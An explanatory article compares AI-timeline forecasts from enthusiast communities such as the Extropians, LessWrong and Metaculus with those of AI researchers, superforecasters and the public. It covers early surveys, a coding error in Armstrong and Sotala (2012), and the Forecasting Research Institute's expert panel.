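# How AI Enthusiast Communities and Experts Differ in Forecasting Rapid Technological Change

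## The groups and the forecasts being compared

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence are estimates of when machines will match people in most cognitive work and how fast society will change once they do. These estimates vary widely, partly by group. Futurists, transhumanists, researchers trying to build general AI, and regulars of certain online forums have tended to give earlier dates than AI researchers as a whole. Which group's forecasts to use depends on why the groups differ.

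An enthusiast community is a group whose members join largely out of interest in rapid technological change, whatever they do for a living. An expert is someone with professional standing in a relevant field, such as an academic AI researcher, an engineer at an AI company or an economist. An expert can also belong to an enthusiast community.

### The enthusiast communities

Most of these communities share an idea that is older than any of them. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits its first clear statement to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better successor, and Good called the runaway result an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence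 would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. Writers call this break the singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted dates for several milestones by extrapolating the exponential growth of computing power. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists them as human computing capacity in supercomputers by 2010, "mind uploading" (moving a person's mind into a computer) by 2030 and the singularity by 2045.

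The Extropians were the first community to argue about all this together and at length. Max More and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. According to *The Extropian Creed*, by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, the first print run was 50 copies, the e-mail list began in 1991 and the first conference was held in 1994. The Extropians discussed life extension, machine intelligence, space and uploading. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) presented their philosophy as one form of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story in the British newspaper *The Observer*, was less solemn, describing a Californian cult of boundless optimists who wanted to live forever and privatise the oceans.

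In a 1999 exchange preserved in Eliezer Yudkowsky's message *Re: Nextropians*, another member recalls that the list once admitted only paying members and forbade them to copy posts to anyone else. These rules filtered participants so strongly that opinions on the list are poor evidence of what technically minded people in general thought in the early 1990s.

Bostrom was part of the movement he describes. He founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce in 1998, partly to give the movement academic respectability, and by 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. Yudkowsky later founded LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI whose regulars call themselves rationalists. Its readership overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Both groups poll their own members about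 AI. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum for the year of AGI, the year of the singularity and the year things go "crazy". Two of the questions were designed to align with a 2023 LessWrong survey, so the two forums' answers are roughly comparable. They are hard to compare with an academic survey because respondents could define "crazy" as they wished.

AGI researchers (those who work explicitly on artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most cognitive work) count as both enthusiasts and experts, because they chose the subject and work on it professionally. In 2011 they amounted to a conference of a couple of hundred people. Goertzel and the writer James Barrat e-mailed the participants afterwards. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that 60 replied out of more than 200 registrations, and that nearly half of those who replied expected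 AGI before 2030. It has since become harder to say who counts as an AGI researcher, because the largest AI companies now say they are building AGI.

Two newer communities, r/singularity and Metaculus, are much bigger and easier to join. The Reddit forum r/singularity had roughly 4.0 million members according to The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, about 240,000 of whom had joined within a year. Joining takes one click, so membership is weak evidence of conviction, though posting may be stronger evidence. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) draws on posts from r/singularity, r/islam, r/Christianity and r/Buddhism, among other places where people discuss existential questions. Metaculus is a site where users assign probabilities to future events and can later see how they scored. In its review *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity with roots in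 effective altruism, says Metaculus's combined forecasts have a good record on near-term politics and economics, but suspects that the people who answer its AGI question are unusually interested in AI.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Other groups' forecasts are usually compared with those of academic AI researchers. The largest survey of these researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2024), collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at top AI venues. Most people who publish at these venues do not work on AGI. 80,000 Hours points out that a researcher can build a publishing career on one family of algorithms without thinking hard about where the whole field is going.

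Experts also disagree among themselves. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed specialists in language processing and found that 58% agreed that AGI should be an important concern for their field and 57% that recent research had brought it significantly closer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) polled AI experts and found that 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These last two figures total more than 100%, so some respondents must have agreed with both statements.

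Staff at AI companies see new models before anyone else, and their employers raise money based on what those models might become. 80,000 Hours treats company leaders as both well informed and biased, which seems right. The comparison includes economists because a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would have to appear in output, wages and investment, where they have long experience tracking the spread of new technologies.

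Superforecasters are people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. They are useful to survey because they are chosen for their past scores rather than any special interest in AI, but many know little about the subject. 80,000 Hours notes that the 33 superforecasters in one 2022 exercise made predictions about the growth of training compute, the computation used to build a model, that soon proved wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys several of these groups side by side. Its April and May 2026 round drew 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public, according to AIMultiple, an industry-analysis site.

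### Overlapping membership

Enthusiast communities and experts overlap heavily. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky as notable members, along with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of academic AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More says that Silicon Valley later gave millions to organisations that grew out of the Extropian movement. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* describes rationalists and effective altruists as now "ubiquitous" both among the people who develop AI and among those who warn against it. A company founder's forecast of a short timeline may therefore come from an insider, an enthusiast, or someone who is both.

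Some people also make forecasts more typical of the other group. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives less than a 1% chance that AI will do nearly all human work at human cost or less by 2043, although its authors describe themselves as so bullish on AI that they are investing their careers in it. Bostrom reports that transhumanists disagreed about the singularity, with some expecting no sudden change from AI. Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters, gave much earlier dates than other superforecasters did. According to 80,000 Hours, its members were already interested in AI.

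Comparing groups also requires someone to classify the forecasters. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, compared published predictions by AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and "others", and acknowledges that the sorting was quick and imprecise. A colleague did most of it, using his own knowledge of the fields and some searching. Grace suspects that he may have perceived people as futurists partly because they sounded confident about futuristic technology. If so, some of the difference between the groups' predictions comes from how people were classified. Comparisons of experts with enthusiasts are comparisons of averages between groups with blurred boundaries, so it matters in each case who assigned people to the groups.

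### How a timeline is stated

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. A full timeline gives, for every year *t*, the probability *F(t)* that AI will have reached that level by then. People usually quote only one point, most often the median, which is the year when *F(t)* reaches 50%. The academic researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Quoting only 2047 leaves out the 10% chance they saw within about four years, and two groups with the same median can disagree sharply about the near term.

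Dates for "AGI" from different sources may refer to different events, so the event matters as much as the year. The 2023 survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable. The 50% year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for all occupations, although an occupation seems to be just a set of tasks. The change of wording therefore moved the answer by 69 years within one population. The AGI question on Metaculus has a four-part definition that includes robotic manipulation. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict for including this, and too lenient because it doesn't require long stretches of independent work or new scientific insight.

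A further claim is that AI will bring fast transformative change, meaning change to society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution within years or a few decades. A person can expect AGI soon but think its effects on society will take longer. Conversely, 23% of respondents in the 2022 language-processing survey accepted the prospect of revolutionary change but denied that AGI was an important concern.

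Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in five of the events that a calibrated forecaster calls 20% likely will occur. Nobody can check the calibration of a single AGI timeline, because AGI will arrive at most once. People can check a track record, which is a set of past forecasts scored against outcomes under a stated rule. They can then argue about whether skill at near-term questions carries over to a question as unfamiliar and distant as AGI.

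### AI capability in late 2026

People are rereading old forecasts because some of the predicted dates have passed. Vinge's thirty-year forecast period ended in 2023, and *Is This the Singularity?* revisits his essay in light of news from 2026, including Anthropic's report that its own models wrote 80% of its new code in May.

The most useful measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff rate tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then look for the length at which models still succeed. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. Relaying reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles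 roughly every 3.6 months. The models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its employees found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). OpenAI had already released a successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it calls its new frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. All three large American laboratories released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

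METR also spent from August to October inside Anthropic, examining internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main estimate, which is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably comes from using AI in the work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders must take much on trust. Other claims are more dramatic. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes the head of AI at Meta saying that "superintelligence is arriving", after a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, though nobody had verified the proof.

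### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that enthusiasts are "biased" about AI usually run together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the groups forecast differently. Supporting it requires asking both groups the same question, with the same definition, at about the same time, and getting different curves. If the difference shrinks once wording and date match, the claim weakens. Superforecasters' answers from 2022 are often compared with Metaculus answers from 2025, but the Metaculus median had fallen by decades since 2020, so the gap may partly reflect the date. Grace adds that people who volunteer public predictions give earlier dates than people surveyed more or less at random, so a collection of published predictions will lean early whoever made them.

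Another claim is that the difference comes from selection, meaning who joins, stays or speaks, rather than from what members learn after joining. The best support would be evidence that people already forecast early dates before they joined, or that members who forecast late dates tend to leave. If newcomers arrive with ordinary views and shift afterwards, the cause is something else, perhaps knowledge or social pressure. Grace finds it hard to imagine that selection plays no part among AGI researchers, since optimists about AGI are more likely to make it their career. But she names two other possible explanations, overoptimism about one's own project and real expertise, and concludes that all three would produce similar-looking curves. Even a proven selection effect would not show who is right, since a group can also be selected because its members noticed something early.

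The remaining claim is that enthusiasts and experts treat the same evidence differently. The tool for stating this exactly is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an academic gives 10% to AGI by some date (odds of 1 to 9) and a forum regular gives 50% (1 to 1). A new result appears, and both judge it three times as probable if AGI is coming by then as if it is not. The academic moves to odds of 1 to 3, or 25%, and the regular to 3 to 1, or 75%. The gap has grown from 40 points to 50, although both weighed the evidence identically. A gap that persists or widens after big news therefore does not show that the groups treat evidence differently. A difference in the factor by which each person's odds changed would show it, and measuring that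 factor requires each person's probability before and after seeing the same material. If the factors match across groups, the claim of unequal treatment fails, however far apart the final probabilities are.

The reactions to METR's autumn work show how hard it is to judge from the outside whether forecasters weigh evidence differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger from the rationalist community, takes the Anthropic findings as a sign that AI able to improve itself without people may be less than a year off. He also says that he barely changed his mind, because he had already made his large updates. Ramez Naam, who also comes from the futurist side, argues the reverse in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks than the benchmark charts imply, and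 that the discrepancy is growing. Their whole disagreement could be due to different data and starting points, since Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published the kind he wants, and Mowshowitz started from a more alarmed position.

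## What collected predictions and early surveys show

The early evidence on whether the groups forecast differently comes from a collection of public statements about when human-level AI would arrive and a series of polls, most of them taken at AI conferences. In some of the polls, several groups answered the same questions, which makes comparing them fairer. People with ties to the enthusiast communities gathered most of this evidence.

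### The MIRI collection of predictions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with 65 entries. The editors removed duplicates, survey results entered as one person's prediction, statements that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. They also added a few missing predictions.

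Most predictors never stated a probability, so researchers had to convert their statements into years. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), did this first. He used the midpoint if a person gave a range, and the year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving if they stated it. AI Impacts later used two numbers instead. The "minimum probable year" is the earliest year by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The "maximum improbable year" is the latest year by which it implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. A prediction that AI will arrive in about 2045 yields 2045 for both, while a prediction that AI won't be here by 2080 yields only a maximum improbable year, 2080.

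Both methods can mislead. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" probably means nearly the same thing as someone who expects it "within about 100 years", but the midpoint rule can put them 50 years apart. Someone who remarks that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a minimum probable year of 3000, whatever date they have in mind. On the cleaned data, Armstrong's method gives an overall median of 2030 and the minimum probable year gives 2037. Some statements don't yield a meaningful date under any method. Among the answers that the World Economic Forum (2018) printed, Goertzel's was 8 December 2026, because it is his sixtieth birthday and he wanted a great party. The AI researcher Kenneth Stanley's was "between 20 and 2,000 years", which the midpoint rule would turn into the year 3028.

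AI Impacts then sorted the predictors into four groups. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these median minimum probable years:

| Group | People | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

According to Grace, about 85% of the AGI researchers, which would be 11 of the 13, gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by only about five years, but the least optimistic differed by at least sixty. Both groups included people who expected AI soon, but few AGI researchers gave very late dates.

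Medians from groups this small are imprecise. The median of six people lies halfway between the third and fourth dates, so moving one person to another category can shift it by decades. If the six futurists were a random sample of all futurists, the chance that all six dates would fall on the same side of the true median would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The true median would therefore lie between the earliest and latest of the six dates with about 97% confidence, and no narrower pair of those dates would reach 95%. For the 13 AGI researchers, a similar range runs from the third-earliest date to the third-latest. Both ranges assume random sampling, but these people chose to speak.

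Differences in when people made their predictions may also distort the comparison. The post-2000 statements span at least 12 years, and AI Impacts did not check whether AGI researchers tended to make theirs earlier. Someone who expected AI in 25 years would have named 2026 if they spoke in 2001 and 2037 if they spoke in 2012. Before 2000, the order of the groups was reversed, with a median predicted year of 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists. AI Impacts thinks this is at least partly because the AI researchers' statements were mostly very early, and people in every period have tended to predict AI a similar number of years ahead.

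### The Armstrong and Sotala error

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed the original 95 predictions in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* and reached the opposite conclusion, that expert predictions were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts. They counted 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert, and calculated how many years ahead each predictor had placed AI. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert predictions. Graphs of the two sets looked almost identical, and a graph of 15 predictions that had already failed looked much the same. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a strong hint that experts and non-experts were using similar psychological procedures to arrive at a date.

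Four years later, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala had not compared experts with non-experts. Their public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It did have eight columns recording how each person had arrived at a prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" label seems to have covered both experts who offered only their intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Of the predictions, 62 had that label and 33 did not, which matches the numbers in the 2012 paper. Sotala confirms the mistake in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. He had coded the data, and a miscommunication led to a misreading of what his codes meant.

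As a result, Kurzweil, Good, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appear at least once with the "expert authority" label and at least once without it. These repeats make up only a little over 10% of the data, but Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were also classed as non-experts, even though both work in AI. Grace finds it unsurprising that the two sets looked alike, because whether someone gives reasons on a particular occasion is fairly random. Kurzweil, for example, gives much the same date whether or not he mentions hardware trends.

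Grace did not have time to repeat the analysis with proper labels for expertise. Armstrong instead measured how far ahead people in AI Impacts' four groups had placed AI, and she published his figures with her correction:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

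Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse", and one person out of eight would be enough to give the 13% for "others". Still, AGI researchers resemble futurists here more than other AI researchers. Earlier statements by AGI researchers can't alone explain the gap, because the measure counts years from the date of each statement. The claim that the groups are indistinguishable therefore doesn't hold in these data, although they first seemed to support it.

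Sotala maintains that the paper's broader conclusion, that experts are poor at predicting AI, still holds despite the error. Experts disagreed by decades, and many of their past predictions failed. Psychologists who study expertise have also found that people develop good judgment mainly on tasks that give them feedback, and nobody predicting human-level AI gets any. These are reasonable grounds for doubting every group's accuracy, but they don't show whether the groups differ.

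The error also did not affect the paper's test of a popular jibe that futurists expect the great breakthrough just in time to save themselves from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* defines it as the claim that most favourable predictions fall at the latest date still within the predictor's lifetime. Armstrong and Sotala took 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, and compared the predicted date with the expected date of death. The two dates were within five years of each other for only 12 predictions (22%). If the law held, 70-year-olds would also predict much shorter waits than 30-year-olds, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

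These tests are evidence against the claim that predictions cluster near the end of the forecaster's life. They don't rule out a looser claim, that people prefer dates they could live to see. A 30-year-old and a 50-year-old who both expect AI in 20 years would fit that claim, but their forecasts would show no correlation with age.

### Why published dates lean early

Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists this among several biases that affect which predictions are published. People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't hold, which favours unusual dates, both early and late. Events that seem close also cause more concern, so authors and publishers pay more attention to them.

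Other late predictions are missing because of how people collect them. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation. The MIRI collection recorded Kurzweil's prediction but none by Kapor, who took the other side. More careful collecting solves only part of this problem. If ten authors wrote books about life in 2050, and each expected AI in a different decade of this century, those who expected it before 2050 would describe it. The rest would write about other things, so anyone who later searched the books would find only the early dates.

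Surveys suffer less from these filters because answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and most people agree to answer before seeing the questions. AI Impacts therefore estimated the size of the bias by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. The median prediction from AI researchers was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in interviews by Alexander Kruel. For AGI researchers, the median was 2033 in public statements, 2031 in Kruel's interviews, and 2040 in a 2009 conference survey. AI Impacts puts the overall bias at less than a decade, but stresses that the groups were only roughly matched and that Kruel's interviews appear on both sides of the comparison.

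That bias is too small to explain the differences between the groups. AGI researchers and other AI researchers were 18 years apart in their public statements and 31 years apart in Kruel's interviews, where they were asked for their views. The bias probably makes every group's published dates too early without creating the gap between them.

### The first conference surveys

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. All but four were actively doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists their median dates for AI passing the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. They gave a 50% chance that AI could do third-grade schoolwork by 2030 and Nobel-quality science by 2045. AI Impacts thinks people who attend such a conference are likely to be highly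 selected for optimism about how soon AI will arrive.

Few respondents thought the field's main need was money. The survey asked how an extra $100 billion would change their dates (a typo made this $1 billion for some respondents), and the answers moved by only a few years. Several thought massive funding would slow the work down by turning researchers into fundraisers and administrators. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the survey, points out that the respondents would have received the money themselves, so their scepticism was probably sincere. This is some evidence against the idea that AGI researchers give early dates to attract funding, though they could still have been sincerely overconfident.

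The same article reports a poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI, at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. Of these, 41% thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. Goertzel and colleagues say their own results broadly agree with this poll, because both suggest that many informed people expect human-level AI around the middle of the century or sooner. That is a generous reading of a poll in which about four in five respondents chose "more than 50 years" or "never". The AGI-09 attendees look more optimistic, although some of the difference may come from the wording, since simulating "every aspect of human intelligence" is much harder than passing the Turing test.

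*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports on 35 questionnaires collected at an FHI conference in January 2011, a response rate of about 41%. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. The 50% date is ten years later than the AGI-09 date for the Turing test, and the 90% date is 75 years later.

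The respondents included eight people in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, six philosophers, and others from fields as distant as literature. Most had already thought a lot about machine intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between fields in views on the consequences of AI, who would build it or what type it would be, and concluded that opinions had little to do with formal background. Interest in the subject may matter more than profession, but comparisons among groups of six or eight would detect only very large differences. Sandberg and Bostrom call the poll informal and the group "already self-selected".

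### Four samples, one questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. The first was participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of whom were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The second came from two AGI conferences in Oxford. The third was the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Of the 549 people asked, 170 (31%) replied.

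Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is a lower bar than in the later AI Impacts surveys, where machines must beat people at every task. Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of such AI existing, and within 30 years. The table gives the medians.

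| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |

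The AGI attendees' year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was eight to ten years earlier than the other groups', but all the groups gave nearly the same year for a 10% chance. Enthusiasts and experts in this survey disagreed most about what would happen after AI reached human level. The median AGI attendee gave a 90% chance that far superhuman machines would follow within 30 years, while the median top author gave a 50% chance. Few in any group expected such machines within two years of human-level AI.

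AGI attendees gave earlier dates than the top authors but were more pessimistic about the outcome. On average, they gave a 24% probability to an extremely bad long-run result, meaning an existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the top authors. They were also more likely to think that copying a brain in software could contribute to human-level AI (46%, compared with none of the top authors). This idea is close to the "uploading" that the Extropians discussed.

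Müller and Bostrom's combined 50% year of 2040 depends heavily on who replied. AGI conference attendees made up 42% of the respondents, and the other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. Müller and Bostrom had hosted the AGI conferences, so those attendees knew who was asking, while most of the Greek researchers and top authors probably did not. If researchers who found the question silly were the most likely to ignore it, the true medians in the groups with low response rates would be later, and the gap between those groups and the AGI attendees would be wider.

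AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives 2040 as the top authors' 50% year, the same as for the AGI attendees, but the original paper gives 2050. The AI Impacts page takes its figures from a 2014 book by Bostrom. All three of the top authors' dates on the page match those for the whole sample, so the 2040 date is probably a copying error.

### Comparing conferences directly

A survey by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, published in 2018, separated experts from non-experts. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), the respondents were 200 authors at AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 online readers of an article about Libratus, a program that had beaten professional poker players. The median 50% years were 2065 for the AI authors, 2061 for the roboticists and 2039 for the readers. Walsh's non-experts thus gave by far the earliest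 dates, whereas the six people outside AI and futurism in the MIRI collection gave the latest. Walsh's readers had chosen to read about an AI success, which may explain why they resemble futurists more than they resemble those six people. The category "non-expert" includes too many kinds of people to be a useful comparison group.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' own survey is the most careful of the early comparisons. In the summer of 2018 they approached randomly chosen attendees at two mainstream AI conferences in Stockholm, ICML and IJCAI, and at an enthusiasts' conference in Prague on human-level AI (HLAI), which included that year's AGI conference. They received 164 complete responses, 119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague. The paper reports completion rates of 37.5% for the mainstream conferences and 50.6% for HLAI, but its counts of invitations and responses give 42% and 38%, so HLAI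 attendees were no more likely to complete the survey.

Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, using either many specialised systems together or one broadly capable system. The questions did not use the term AGI or any similar label. Across the whole sample, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years.

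To separate the effect of the conference from other differences, the researchers fitted a regression:

log(years until 50% likely) = constant + β × (attended HLAI) + terms for job, region and gender

A negative β means HLAI attendees expected a shorter wait than otherwise similar people. For a single system able to do 99% of tasks, β was −0.774. If the logarithms are natural, this multiplies the wait by e^(−0.774), or about 0.46, so 50 years becomes 23. For specialised systems doing half of all tasks, β was −0.378, which cuts the wait by about a third, but the evidence for any difference was weaker. The journal version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), adds that attendees of the different conferences made similar forecasts for automation in the coming decade. Their forecasts differed in the more extreme scenarios, where HLAI attendees gave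 a median of 15 years for 90% of tasks.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, because fewer years separated their 10% and 90% dates. This narrower range may mostly result from their shorter forecasts rather than from overconfidence. If a person halves the wait until each date in a forecast, the number of years between the 10% and 90% dates halves too. The HLAI effect on that range was −0.758 for the 99% system, almost the same as the effect on the 50% date, and for specialised systems doing 99% of tasks the two effects were identical. Relative to the length of the wait, HLAI attendees were about as uncertain as everyone else.

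The researchers made one crude check of forecaster quality by flagging 41 people who had given a probability of exactly 0% or 100% to some near-term event, because nobody without inside information should be that certain. Accounting for this barely changed the HLAI effect, which went from −0.774 to −0.737 for the 99% system, so careless forecasters don't seem to be the source of the difference.

The conference a person attended was still a poor guide to their forecast. Conference, job, region and gender together explained only 6% to 16% of the variation in the 50% dates, depending on the scenario. Most of the disagreement was among people who matched on all four.

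## What recent surveys and expert panels show

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that most disagreement about AI timelines is within groups rather than between them, and larger studies have since found much the same. Since 2025, researchers have put the same questions to several kinds of expert, to superforecasters and to the public at about the same time, which avoids the differences in date and wording that weaken many earlier comparisons. However, the two main studies group people by profession and have no category for enthusiasts.

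### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for three years. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

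FRI looked for prominent people. The computer scientists include 41 professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions, and the economists include 54. Twenty of the 76 industry respondents work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy group includes staff of Brookings, RAND, Epoch AI and GovAI. Most of the public sample had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. FRI weights their answers to match the national population, but this can't easily correct for an unusual willingness to fill in long surveys about the future.

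Each question has a date and a rule for settling the answer, and panellists explain their forecasts in writing. The first three waves covered general AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption. Later waves appear in Forecasting Research Institute reports such as *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers answers from late 2025, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May 2026. The table gives typical forecasts on five questions from these waves.

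| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US rideshare trips in autonomous vehicles, end of 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of US sales of newly approved drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| World capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Three companies with five or fewer employees are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
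| AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Each group is the most bullish on at least one question in this table. Experts expect the most autonomous vehicles and data centres, superforecasters expect the most from drug discovery and software, and the public expects tiny, highly valued companies soonest. A single question could make any of the three look like the optimists, so the overall pattern across many questions is better evidence.

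### How different the groups are

Across the first three waves, FRI compared every pair of its four expert groups on 68 questions where a higher or lower answer clearly means more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. FRI considers this close to what chance would produce, though chance alone would produce about 20. A few of the differences may therefore be real, but it is hard to tell because the same people appear in many of the comparisons.

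This result counts against the popular beliefs that economists are unusually sceptical about AI and that people who work in the industry are unusually optimistic. The groups may still differ, because with about 70 people in each, their averages must be roughly a third of a standard deviation apart (a measure of how much individual answers vary) for the difference to be statistically significant. A smaller gap could exist on every question and go undetected on most of them.

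Comparisons with the public can detect smaller differences, of about an eighth of a standard deviation, because they use larger samples: all 339 experts and 1,400 members of the public. The public's medians implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%, and FRI could not distinguish the two in 9%. Individual forecasts from the two groups still overlap a great deal. FRI calculates that a randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. If chance means a coin toss, the expert would give the faster forecast about 58% of the time.

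Superforecasters' predictions were statistically indistinguishable from experts' in 69% of forecasts. Superforecasters predicted less progress in 26% and more in 4%. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute also found that superforecasters usually predicted less progress when the two groups differed.

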